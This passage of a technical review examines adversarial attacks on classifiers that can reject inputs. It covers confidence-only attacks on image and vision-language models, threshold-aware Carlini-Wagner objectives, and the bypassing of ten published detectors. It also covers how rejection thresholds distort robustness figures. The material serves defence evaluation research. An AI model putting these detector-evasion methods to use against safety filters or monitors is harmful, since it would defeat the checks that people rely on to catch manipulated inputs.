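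*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduces ACE, an attack that changes a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels. ACE computes how each pixel affects the confidence, then takes one step that lowers the confidence if the predicted label is correct and raises it if the label is wrong. If the step changes the label, the attack halves the step size and tries again, up to 15 times. Monitoring the classifier's overall accuracy would not reveal the attack.

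They measured the damage with a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all coverages. (*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the similar error-reject curve, which uses the share of inputs rejected instead of coverage.) On ImageNet, changing each pixel value by at most 0.005, little more than one brightness level, made almost all of one network's most confident 20% of answers wrong. The attack also worked without access to the network's gradients. Using ten other networks as stand-ins, it raised the area under a ResNet50's curve from 0.070 to 0.437, while accuracy stayed at 76.0%.

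A risk-coverage curve holds the share of accepted images fixed, so the damage appears as extra mistakes among them. With a threshold fixed in advance, part of the damage would instead appear as rejected correct answers. Either way, the attack also turns some rejected mistakes into accepted ones. In the linear example with τ = 0.9, the classifier rejects a misclassified image 0.8 past the boundary but accepts it once the attack pushes it another 0.30. Researchers who attack only correctly classified images miss these cases.

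A model's owner can also cause rejections. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows how to train a model to be less confident on chosen kinds of input while keeping the correct labels. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes such an attack, Mirage, as a way for an institution to deny service to some people under the pretext of caution. Since nobody alters the inputs, a perturbation budget does not apply. The attack would affect only the clean rejection rate, and would barely change it if the affected inputs are a small part of the test set.

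### Reversed confidence in vision-language models

Refusal attacks also work on models that give written answers to questions about images. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, altered images by at most 8/255 per pixel value and required every character of the model's answer to stay the same. They tested all 84 combinations of four models, three question sets and seven confidence measures.

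On clean images, a typical measure gave a random correct answer higher confidence than a random wrong one 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and question set. Under attack, this fell to 9% or less. The result was below the 50% expected from guessing in 83 of the 84 combinations. This attacker knew which answers were correct. An attacker who does not know can instead lower the model's confidence where it starts high and raise it where it starts low. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this on two measures, and the figure fell to between 26% and 46%.

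A fixed threshold accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, the system accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model and question set, accuracy among accepted answers dropped from 74.4% to 18.2%. Half of the answers in that test were correct, so accepting everything would have given 50%. The model's ordinary accuracy did not change. Counting rejections as safe would include the newly accepted mistakes but leave out the correct answers that the system now rejected.

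An attack that keeps a model's answer fixed gives clearer evidence about confidence than one that also changes the answer. The attacks in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) cut the confidence that text models state in words by up to 30% on average, but often changed the answers as well.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues' attack needs the model's gradients and a separate search for each image, and the altered images did not work well on other models. Heavy JPEG compression reduced the range over which the attack could move the confidence by between a quarter and two-thirds. On long answers, some confidence measures stayed above chance for two of the four models. The results therefore apply most directly to models with public weights, where an attacker can compute the gradients and supply the image.

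## What the attack finds when the classifier can abstain

An unmodified Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the nearest input that gets a wrong label, whether or not the classifier would reject that input. With κ = 0, it stops where the top two classes nearly tie. Two tied classes can each have a probability of at most 0.5, so any confidence threshold above 0.5 rejects an exact tie, however many classes there are.

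This can badly distort a measurement. The five images in the linear example are at distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 from the boundary. With a threshold of 0.9 and a budget of 2.5, the attack finds a wrong label for each of the first four images with a confidence of 0.5, so the classifier rejects all four. The attack finds nothing within the budget for the fifth. A researcher who counts rejection as safe would report an adversarial accuracy of 100%. But the classifier would accept wrong labels for the first two images at distances of 1.60 and 2.10, so the correct figure under that counting rule is 60%.

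### Adversarial examples that looked easy to catch

Feature squeezing compares a network's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, made the copy with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 block. They added up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities and rejected an image if the total was high.

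They attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the l2, l-infinity and l0 versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. The AUC was 0.995 on MNIST and 0.871 on CIFAR-10. At the threshold with the best overall accuracy, the detector rejected 99.3% of attacked images and 1.7% of clean ones on MNIST, and 95.3% of attacked images and 20.3% of clean ones on CIFAR-10.

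Xu and colleagues note that the attacks are easy to catch partly because they change the image as little as possible. In the linear example, the unmodified attack produces a perturbation of length 2, where the classes tie. Suppose the filter removes a tenth of the perturbation and changes nothing else. The correct class then leads by 0.4, its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and the score is about 0.20, above the MNIST threshold of 0.115. A perturbation of length 5 would put the wrong class ahead by 6. Removing a tenth of it would still leave the wrong class ahead by 5, and the score would be only 0.008.

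The experiment didn't include longer perturbations. Xu and colleagues changed only the number of steps from the default settings, so κ stayed at 0. They state that they did not consider an attacker who adapts to the detector, and they expected adapting to be difficult.

A simpler defence, which blurs each image with a 3 × 3 average before classifying it, was easy to get past. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that blurring removed the wrong label from 80% of the unmodified attack's examples. They then treated the blur as an extra first layer of the network and attacked the two together, and the mean distance was no greater than without the blur. Feature squeezing should be somewhat harder to get past, because the attacker has to keep the outputs on the original and squeezed images similar.

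A very large margin can also give an attack away. The confidence rounds to 1 once the winning logit is far enough ahead, but the logit itself can keep growing. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, therefore reject images whose top logit is too high. For each class, they take the top logits of correctly classified training images and set the limit at

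Q3 + k(Q3 − Q1),

where Q1 and Q3 are the 25th and 75th percentiles. They chose k separately for each network, between 2.2 and 4.9, so that no clean image exceeded its limit.

Ozbulak and colleagues tested the rule on two attacks, including Carlini-Wagner with κ at 40, and report that it covers 26% of the adversarial space on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% on ImageNet. These figures are shares of a range of logits, not detection rates. If the limit for a class is 25 and the most extreme adversarial image reaches 100, the formula gives 75%, even if every other adversarial image stays below 25 and is accepted. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows the rule can cap the logits. They did not test such an attack and propose the rule only as a first check that requires little computation.

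### Raising kappa

The simplest correction to the attack is to raise κ. The objective is still ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), but the logit loss f now keeps falling until the target class leads by κ. In the linear example, the solution lies at a distance of (4 + κ)/2, so raising κ from 0 to 6 moves it from 2 to 5. The smallest c that works also rises from 2 to 5. The search for c must therefore count a run as successful only if the margin reaches κ. Otherwise it would return a c of about 2, which leaves the classes almost tied.

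| κ | Distance | Confidence | Decision at τ = 0.9 | Decision at τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | reject | reject |
| 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.90 | accept | reject |
| 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.99 | accept | accept |
| 6 | 5 | 0.998 | accept | accept |

Raising κ does not always make the test stronger. With a threshold of 0.9 and a budget of 4, the classifier rejects the image found at κ = 0, and the image found at κ = 6 is outside the budget. The attack finds a mistake that the classifier accepts within the budget only when κ is between 2.2 and 4.

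With two classes, the confidence threshold determines the right κ. With ten classes and a threshold of 0.9, a margin of 4.39 guarantees acceptance, but the classifier may accept an image with a margin as low as 2.20. A researcher therefore has to try several values of κ for each image and keep the closest misclassified image that the classifier accepts. The right range of κ also depends on the scale of the logits. If all the logits in the linear example were 100 times larger, a κ of 6 would move the solution only from 2 to 2.03.

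κ controls the wrong quantity when the rejection rule doesn't use confidence. In the linear example, the rule that rejects anything more than 1.5 units from the nearer class centre accepts the attack's output only when κ is between 1 and 7. A κ of 40 would push the image far past the training data, and the rule would reject it.

Carlini and Wagner originally used high values of κ to test whether adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, attacked one with κ from 0 to 40, and counted how often the resulting examples also fooled the other. The share rose steadily to nearly 100% at a κ of about 20. When the second network was defensively distilled, the share reached 100% only at a κ of 40.

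Neither network could abstain, so this is indirect evidence about rejection. It suggests that high-κ examples don't depend on the exact position of one network's boundary. The test is also useful when a defence hides its gradients, because a researcher can attack an ordinary network with a high κ, then check whether the defended classifier accepts and mislabels the resulting examples.

A κ above 0 can also make detection figures harder to interpret. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ at 10 on three models that label images by comparing them with short texts, then tried to detect the adversarial images by the models' confidence. The AUC for Carlini-Wagner was 66% to 73% on CIFAR-10 and about 99% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes. For PGD on CIFAR-10, it was 90% to 94%.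 None of these attacks targeted the confidence score.

A high AUC here doesn't necessarily mean that a confidence threshold would have worked. With ten classes, a margin of 10 implies a confidence of at least 0.9996, which is higher than many clean images get. The detection score in this test was the confidence, so the detector may have separated some attacked images because their confidence was too high. An ordinary threshold would accept those images. Many images may also never have reached the margin, because the attack used a single value of c and only 200 steps.

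### A margin the attack cannot reach

Suppose the pixel limits in the linear example stop the attack at a distance of 4.5. The wrong class can then lead by at most 5, which gives it a confidence of 0.993. A classifier with a threshold of 0.99 would accept that image, but an attack with κ = 6 would count as a failure. To avoid this, the evaluation should check every image the search produces against the actual rejection rule, whether or not the image reached κ.

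Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, encountered this limit with a network that rates how visible a small object is in a CT scan. The attack's success rate hardly changed as they raised κ to about 0.5, then dropped sharply. They explain that the optimiser could not achieve a larger margin. For their main tests they set κ to 0.01, and the attack fooled the network's rating on 52% of images. Someone who had tried only a much larger κ would have concluded that the network was far more robust. (The value of 0.5 isn't comparable with κ in other studies, because this network outputs one number between 0 and 1, which the researchers converted into scores for four classes.)

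### Maximising confidence within a budget

A fixed-budget attack doesn't need a κ. Stutz and colleagues search for the perturbation that solves

maximise max_{k≠y} p_k(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct class. In the linear example with a budget of 4, the attack goes the full distance and gives the wrong class a confidence of 0.982. The classifier accepts this image at a threshold of 0.9 and rejects it at 0.99. Since no perturbation within the budget gives a more confident mistake, both decisions are also the worst case for this image.

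Ordinary fixed-budget attacks usually maximise the cross-entropy loss, which is the same as minimising the probability of the correct class. With more than two classes, this differs from maximising the probability of a single wrong class. Suppose one altered version of the cat photograph has probabilities of 0.10 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.45 for horse, and another has 0.20, 0.78 and 0.02. The ordinary attack selects the first version, which a threshold of 0.7 rejects, while the confidence attack selects the second, which the same threshold accepts.

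Maximising confidence can be difficult, especially on a network trained to resist it. Stutz and colleagues trained their network to become less confident as a perturbation grows, until it gives every class the same probability at the edge of the budget. Its confidence is nearly flat close to that edge, so a search that starts from a random point there has little gradient to follow. They found that starting from the unaltered image worked well, and they made the attack undo any step that failed to raise the confidence and try a smaller one. The attack still needed up to 1,000 steps on their network, whereas 200 were enough for a network with ordinary adversarial training.

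The 84 runs on SVHN used seven kinds of attack and an l-infinity budget of 0.03. The table compares the confidence-thresholded errors of the two networks.

| Network | Best single run | Worst case over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for low confidence | 23.6% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.1% | 56.0% |

On the best single run, the first network leads by 28.5 points, but using all the runs reduces that lead to 16.9 points. The 23.6% came from the run that started at the unaltered image, and no other single run exceeded 13.7%. Someone who left out that starting point could have reported a little over a third of the true error, or less.

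Stutz and colleagues take the gap between single runs and the worst case as a sign that their network is harder to attack. Its mistakes are certainly harder to find, but an attacker with enough time can also make 84 attempts. The gap also makes the 39.1% less certain than the 56.0%, because different runs kept finding mistakes on different images and further runs might well have found more.

### Adding the rejection score to the objective

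A threshold-aware attack includes the rejection rule itself. Let s(x) be the score that the rule uses, with high values suspicious, so that the classifier rejects an input when s(x) exceeds τ. A minimum-norm version of the attack is then

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · [ max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x + δ) − z_t(x + δ), 0 ) + λ · max( s(x + δ) − τ, 0 ) ].

The first term in the brackets is zero when the target class wins, and the second is zero when the classifier accepts the image. The weight λ puts the two terms on a similar scale. Setting s to the negative of the winning margin and τ to −2.20 gives the linear model's confidence rule at 0.9. The solution then lies at a distance of 3.10, which is exactly the distance to the nearest accepted mistake.

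Both terms need a floor at zero. Otherwise, extra success on one can make up for failure on the other. Suppose that one image gives the target class a margin of 10 but scores 3 above the rejection threshold, while another has a margin of 1 and scores 1 below it. With λ = 1 and no floors, the losses are −7 and −2, so the attack selects the first image, which the classifier rejects. With floors, the losses are 3 and 0, so the attack selects the second, which the classifier accepts and misclassifies.

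In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues maximise the loss instead of minimising it, and call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can fail. They broke all thirteen published defences they examined, almost all of which had already faced attacks designed for them. Inconsistent losses were a common reason the original tests had not broken them.

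Another way to combine the two goals is to treat rejection as one more class. Carlini and Wagner did this for detectors that output a logit d(x), which is positive when the detector considers the image adversarial. They gave the extra class the logit

(d(x) + 1) · max_i z_i(x).

If the highest ordinary logit is 3, the extra class has a logit of 4.5 when d is 0.5, which makes it the top class, and 1.5 when d is −0.5, which leaves an ordinary class on top. This works as long as the highest ordinary logit is positive. The unmodified Carlini-Wagner attack can then run on the enlarged set of classes. It must target an ordinary wrong class, because an untargeted search could count the extra class as a wrong label and return an image that the detector rejects.

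### Ten detectors under attack

Carlini and Wagner used this construction and others to test ten detection schemes from seven papers. They first ran the ordinary l2 attack, as if the attacker didn't know about the detector. They then attacked the classifier and detector together, with full knowledge of both. The table gives results for five of the schemes, using mean l2 distance to measure how much harder each detector made the attack.

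| Detector and dataset | Ordinary attack caught | Distance without detector | Distance with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples, MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network, MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detection network on inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of features, MNIST | most | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement under random dropout, MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

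The first two detectors caught almost all examples from the ordinary attack, but an attacker who knew about them could evade them by increasing the distance by only about a tenth. The third had caught 99% of examples from simpler attacks but was weak even against the ordinary attack, catching 81% of its examples while rejecting 28% of clean inputs.

The density detector compares an image's features with those of training images that have the same label. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner added a separate penalty for low density, modeled on the objective above. They first found an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until the penalty reached zero, which let them use a different c for each stage. The penalty reached zero only when the image was more typical than half of the training images. A detector that accepts most clean images would have a lower threshold, so the distance of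 3.81 probably overstates how much an attacker needs to change the image. On CIFAR-10 they didn't need the penalty, because 80% of the time the ordinary attack produced an image with a higher density than the original.

An attack on the dropout detector can include the rejection score and still give a misleading result. The detector runs the network 30 times, switching off random units each time, and rejects an image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried the extra-class construction, using the variation in place of the detector's logit, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They traced the failure to calculating the variation from probabilities instead of logits, which again left no single c that works along the whole path.

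They then dropped the variation from the objective, fixed several random versions of the network, and summed the usual logit loss over them. If every version gives the target label, the outputs are unlikely to vary much. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported that the detector withstood an attack designed for it.

Carlini and Wagner still considered dropout the only one of the ten schemes not completely broken. On CIFAR-10 it raised the mean distance to 1.1, which they put at about five times the usual distance, although the changes remained invisible. On MNIST, people could start to notice the changes needed to get past the dropout and density detectors.

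Another scheme depended on a quirk of MNIST. It checked for unusual values in the later principal components of an image, which are the directions in which clean images vary least. On MNIST, those directions mostly describe the border pixels, which are almost always black in genuine digits and which the attack had lightened slightly. On CIFAR-10, the same test found no difference between clean and attacked images. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend testing on more than MNIST and reporting how many attacked images a detector catches when it rejects 1% of clean images.

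### Copying the scores of a clean image

Some rejection rules can catch both low-margin and high-margin mistakes. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied compares an image's logits with and without added noise. Images from the Carlini-Wagner attack are less stable under noise than clean images because they lie so close to the decision boundary, while images from PGD are more stable because the attack pushes them far past it. The defence can detect either difference, so raising the confidence doesn't help the attacker.

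Their solution was to choose a clean image x* from another class and search within the budget for an altered image with the same logits:

minimise ‖z(x + δ) − z(x*)‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If the search succeeds, the classifier gives the altered image the other class's label, with logits that look ordinary. On CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack cut the defence's accuracy to 17%, and to 0% when the search averaged over the random noise. This kind of attack would also be a natural test of a limit on high logits, because logits that match a genuine image's would normally fall below the limit.

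If no perturbation within the budget can reproduce the chosen logits, the closest match may still have the correct label, even though another perturbation within the budget would cause a mistake that the classifier accepts. Failure with one x* is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is robust, and the researcher should try other choices of x*.

### Confidence and a trained verifier

In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far directly attacked several rejection rules, including a confidence threshold and their own verifier, the second network that checks the classifier's label. For each test they collected 1,000 adversarial examples that fooled the classifier, 100 for each target class, all made from images it had labelled correctly. They averaged the results over three training runs. The table gives the share of these examples that each rule accepted, with the verifier set to reject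 about 5% of clean images.

| Dataset | Confidence, l-infinity attack | Verifier, l-infinity attack | Verifier, Carlini-Wagner-style l2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 97.2% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 99.9% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

The confidence threshold gave almost no protection once the attack accounted for it. The verifier rejected about 40% or more of the l-infinity examples, but nearly all of the l2 examples got past it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

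The l-infinity figures may still overstate the verifier's robustness. Each example targeted one assigned class, but an attacker who would accept any mistake could try all nine wrong classes and keep whichever one the verifier accepts. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also report each attack separately, and pooling the attacks could raise the share that gets past the verifier.

Besides PGD, which they had used in training, they tried two other l-infinity attacks on the verifier. On CIFAR-10, it accepted 57.5% of the examples from APGD and 57.1% from a combination of AutoAttack and PGD. They see this consistency as a sign that the verifier has learned something general about l-infinity attacks. However, the three attacks could easily miss the same mistakes, because they all had the same budget and took the verifier into account, and the combination finished with the same kind of search as PGD alone.

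The verifier's training examples also imitated the internal activity of clean images from the target class, a feature that Vashagh and Razavi-Far call signature guidance. Signature guidance improved accuracy on clean images but did not help against attacks. The verifier accepted 57.2% of the PGD examples on CIFAR-10 with it and 51.1% without it.

The l2 and l-infinity results aren't directly comparable, and the l2 attack's larger budget may explain part of its success. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image by the full 8/255 gives an l2 length of only 1.74, while the l2 attack had a limit of 3.0.

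The STL-10 results suggest the same thing. For its 96 × 96 pixel images, the l-infinity budget allows an l2 length of up to 5.2, so an l2 limit of 3.0 is comparatively small. STL-10 is also the only dataset on which the verifier accepted fewer l2 examples than l-infinity ones. However, the datasets differ in other ways too, and an l2 attack can concentrate its changes in a few pixels, which an l-infinity attack can't. Repeating the CIFAR-10 test with l2 limits of 0.5 and 1 would help separate the effects of the norm and the budget.

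## Accuracy reported at several rejection thresholds

A rejection threshold is easy to change after training, so papers often report accuracy under attack at several thresholds or plot a curve across all of them. These figures can mislead even when they are all correct, as the five images from the linear example show. Their clean margins are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the attacker has a budget of 2.5.

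| Rejection threshold | Clean images accepted | Accepted mistakes, one fixed set of κ = 0 examples | Accepted mistakes, attack rerun for each threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the third column, a researcher runs the unmodified Carlini-Wagner attack once and checks its results against each threshold. Its four adversarial examples have a confidence of 0.5, so every threshold rejects them. For the last column, the researcher runs a separate threshold-aware attack for each threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, a misclassified input must lie 0.20 beyond the boundary to be accepted, and the attacker can still reach such an input from four of the images. At 0.9 the extra distance is 1.10, which leaves two images within reach. At 0.99 it is 2.30, which leaves none, because even the image closest to the boundary would need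 a perturbation of 2.80.

If rejection counts as safe, the fixed examples give an adversarial accuracy of 100% at all three thresholds. The correct figures are 20%, 60% and 100%.

### One attack set for every threshold

Raising the threshold doesn't change the classifier's confidence on a fixed attacked image, so it can't increase the number of misclassified images that are accepted. The error curve will therefore fall or stay flat for any classifier, and a falling curve is weak evidence for a defence unless the attack was designed to get past the threshold.

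Abbasi and Gagné (2017) plotted curves of this kind in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*. Their ensemble combines networks that each cover only some of the classes with one that covers them all. When the networks' predictions differ, the ensemble averages their outputs, which tends to lower its confidence. Abbasi and Gagné made adversarial examples on a separate network, 9,943 per attack for MNIST and 8,152 for CIFAR-10, and scored the same examples at every threshold. The ensemble's confidence was below 0.5 on most of the examples it misclassified, so a threshold of 0.5 removed far more mistakes than it did for a single network or an ordinary ensemble.

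The attacks never targeted the ensemble, let alone its confidence. The curves show how well it handles examples built for another network, and an attacker who tried to make the specialists agree could do better. Abbasi and Gagné do plot the error on clean images alongside, counting an image as an error if the ensemble mislabels or rejects it. (Their printed formula counts a rejected image twice if its label would have been correct. At a threshold of 0.9, it would give the five-image example a clean error of 80% instead of 40%.)

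The same set of attacks can be used at every threshold if it contains each image's most confident mistake within the budget. In the linear example, this means moving each image the full 2.5. The wrong class then leads by 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the first four images, with confidences of 0.98, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73, and the fifth keeps its correct label. At thresholds of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, the model accepts four, two and none of these mistakes, as in the last column of the table.

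Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, points out that someone attacking a single image doesn't need to know the confidence threshold if it is at least ½. Below ½, the highest wrong-class probability may belong to an image that still gets the correct label. Suppose the model gives the wrong class 0.45 and the correct class 0.50 on one altered image, while on another the wrong class wins with 0.40. With a threshold of 0.35, the model would accept the wrong label on the second image, but an attack that maximised the wrong class's probability would choose the first.

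Knowing the rejection threshold helps an attacker with many images and limited computation, who can stop working on an image once the model misclassifies it without rejecting it. A minimum-norm attack always needs the threshold, because the closest misclassified image that the model accepts depends on where the threshold is set.

Goodfellow mainly proposes pooling attacks image by image, as Stutz and colleagues did on SVHN. Pooling can make a much bigger difference than it did there. If each of 100 attacks fools the classifier on a different one of 100 images, each attack has a success rate of 1%, but together they succeed on all 100 images. When a paper plots a threshold curve for each attack, readers may judge the classifier by its best curve. Goodfellow therefore recommends measuring a defence only by the curve for the combined attack, and using the others to diagnose problems such as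 gradient masking.

### Clean images lost at high thresholds

At a threshold of 0.99, no attack within the budget can cause an accepted mistake, but the classifier also rejects four of the five clean images. A curve that shows only accepted mistakes does not show these rejections.

A success-fail curve, the kind of plot Goodfellow uses, shows both effects. Each threshold gives one point, with the share of clean images accepted and labelled correctly on one axis and the share of images that become accepted mistakes on the other. In the linear example, the points are 100% and 80% both without rejection and at a threshold of 0.6, 60% and 40% at 0.9, and 20% and 0% at 0.99. Beyond 0.6, for each accepted mistake that the threshold removes, it also rejects one clean image that would have been labelled correctly. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm a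 rejection does.

### Comparing classifiers at the same clean rejection rate

Comparing two classifiers at the same threshold can be unfair. Suppose a second linear classifier has the same boundary as the first but logits twice as large. At a threshold of 0.9, it rejects one clean image instead of two, and an attacker can cause three accepted mistakes instead of two, so the first classifier looks more robust. Raising the second classifier's threshold to 0.988 makes it accept and reject the same inputs as the first, so the apparent difference comes entirely from the scale of the logits.

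Stutz and colleagues give each network its own threshold, which they set on 1,000 held-out clean images so that the network rejects at most 1% of those it labels correctly. For their low-confidence network on SVHN, this gave a threshold of about 0.6. They call this setting a "99% true positive rate", where a positive is a clean image that the network accepts. Many papers on detectors instead use "positive" for an attacked image that the detector catches.

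The clean rejection rate also depends on which clean images it covers. A network that mislabels 10% of clean images might reject half of those and 1% of the rest. Its clean rejection rate is then 5.9% over all clean images but 1% over the ones it labels correctly.

*Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) compared its detector, SFAD, with five others, each at its own clean rejection rate. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

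| Detector | What it checks | Clean rejection rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | change after denoising | 0.77% | 13.2% |
| Feature squeezing | change after simplifying the image | 5.07% | 56.2% |
| LID | spacing of neighbours in feature space | 7.30% | 64.5% |
| Deep neural rejection | match to training data at several layers | 10.01% | 44.2% |
| NIC | unusual activity within and between layers | 10.08% | 61.7% |
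| SFAD | confidence and agreement of extra classifiers | 10.90% | 87.7% |

SFAD's lead over NIC and deep neural rejection can't come from rejecting more clean images, because all three reject them at almost the same rate. The comparison with MagNet is much less informative because MagNet rejects fewer clean images. If MagNet rejected additional inputs at random until it matched SFAD's clean rejection rate, its detection rate would rise from 13% to about 22%. Changing its threshold might raise detection further, but the table doesn't show by how much.

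Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested SFAD on MNIST at clean rejection rates below the usual 10%. At 2%, detection fell sharply for PGD attacks with large perturbations and by at most 4 points for the other attacks. At 3%, detection of those other attacks fell by at most 1.76 points. They conclude that SFAD can reject fewer clean images with little loss of detection. However, their attacker didn't know the detector existed. Detection may barely change with the threshold only because the attacked images lie far from it, as the κ = 0 examples do in the linear model.

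### Curves for deep neural rejection

The curves in *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples* avoid several of these problems. Deep neural rejection trains a support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier, on each of three layers of a network. Another SVM combines their outputs into a score for each class, and the system rejects an input if its highest score is below the threshold. The scores fall as an input moves away from the training data.

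The paper plots accuracy under attack against the clean rejection rate, with a curve for each perturbation budget. A reader who is willing to reject 5% of clean images can look up the accuracy at that rate without knowing what the scores mean. The paper's main results use a clean rejection rate of 10%, both for deep neural rejection and for a simpler version that uses only the network's last layer.

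At that rate, both versions had higher accuracy under attack than the undefended network, and deep neural rejection did slightly better than the simpler version. For some budgets on CIFAR-10, the simpler version rejected more attacked images but had lower accuracy, because it made more mistakes on the images it accepted. Comparing only how many attacked images each version rejected would have ranked them in the wrong order at those budgets.

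The attack in this test is adapted to the defence. It maximises the gap between the highest wrong-class score and the correct class's score, and leaves out the rejection class. This is stronger than an unmodified minimum-norm attack, but it may still miss misclassified images that the defence would accept, because these scores don't have to add up to 1. Suppose one altered image scores −1.0 for the correct class and 0.3 for a wrong one, while another scores 0.2 and 0.9. The attack selects the first image because its gap is larger, but a threshold of 0.5 rejects that image and would accept the second. The curves may therefore overstate accuracy, especially at high thresholds.

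The paper also counts a rejection as an error on clean images but as a correct response at every perturbation budget above zero. Under this rule, the linear classifier with a threshold of 0.9 has an accuracy of 60% on clean images, 100% at a budget of 0.1 and 60% again at 2.5. The rise to 100% comes from the change in counting, since a small attack can't make the classifier better. The paper also reports the rejection rate at each budget, so readers can subtract it from the accuracy to find the share of attacked images that the system still labels correctly.

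### Choosing the threshold after the attack

A threshold chosen from attack results may reflect only where one attack stops. On the fixed examples in the first table, a threshold of 0.6 would look best, but the rerun attack causes as many accepted mistakes at 0.6 as it does with no threshold.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, chose a separate threshold for each attack by trying several and recording the best result. Their detector slides a mask across an image and, at each position, measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. It rejects the image if the average of these measurements exceeds the threshold.

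They don't list the clean rejection rates, but their other figures imply them. Recall is the share of attacked images the detector rejects, and precision is the share of rejected images that were attacked. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, which fits the accuracies they report, the clean rejection rate is

recall × (1 / precision − 1).

The table shows this for five of the ten attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with 96% accuracy, using a 7 × 7 pixel mask.

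| Attack | Attacked images rejected | Implied clean rejection rate | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90.0% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76.0% |
| APGD | 82% | 32% | 75.0% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

The share of clean images rejected ranges from 5% to 56% across the rows. A detector with one threshold would reject roughly the same share in every row, so the rows are results for several different detectors. A deployed system can't choose between them without knowing which attack it will face. Accuracy here is the share of clean and attacked images that the detector sorts correctly, so guessing would give 50%.

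The choice of threshold doesn't explain all of the detector's success. Li and colleagues report accuracy above 75% for most attacks with a single threshold of 0.1. But they chose that threshold after looking at attack results, and none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

The worst case comes from a less accurate network, a ResNet-50 with 79.1% accuracy. The best result recorded against BIM rejected 94% of attacked images, but the implied rejection rate for clean images is 91%.

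Li and colleagues also compare their detector's 76% against PGD with about 47% for networks trained on adversarial examples. These two numbers can't show which defence is better, because the 76% includes credit for accepting clean images, while the 47% measures only resistance to adversarial examples. The detector also rejects about 23% of clean images to reach 76%.

### Accuracy based on few accepted inputs

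Accuracy among accepted inputs becomes less certain as the threshold rises, because fewer inputs remain. If n accepted inputs have an accuracy of p, the standard error is about

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For an accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points with 1,000 accepted inputs and 13 points with 20. Ten-point swings in accuracy at the strictest thresholds, where few inputs are accepted, may therefore be due to chance.

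The formula fails when there are no mistakes because it gives an error of zero. A better approach is to find the highest true error rate e that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no mistakes on n accepted images, by solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05. For the classifier that rejects 990 of 1,000 images and labels the other ten correctly, e is 26%. With one accepted image, as in the linear example at 0.99, e is 95%, so classifiers with very different true error rates can have an observed accuracy of 100%.

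Neighbouring points on a threshold curve are mostly computed from the same images, so they don't independently confirm each other. A smooth rise towards 100% can depend on the same handful of inputs throughout.

### Area under the curve

An ROC curve plots the share of attacked images that a detector rejects against the share of clean images it rejects, at every threshold. Carlini and colleagues recommend one for any defence that can refuse inputs, because it shows how many clean images are rejected at each threshold. Many papers reduce the curve to its AUC, which averages the detection rate over all clean rejection rates from 0% to 100%, although most of that range is useless in practice.

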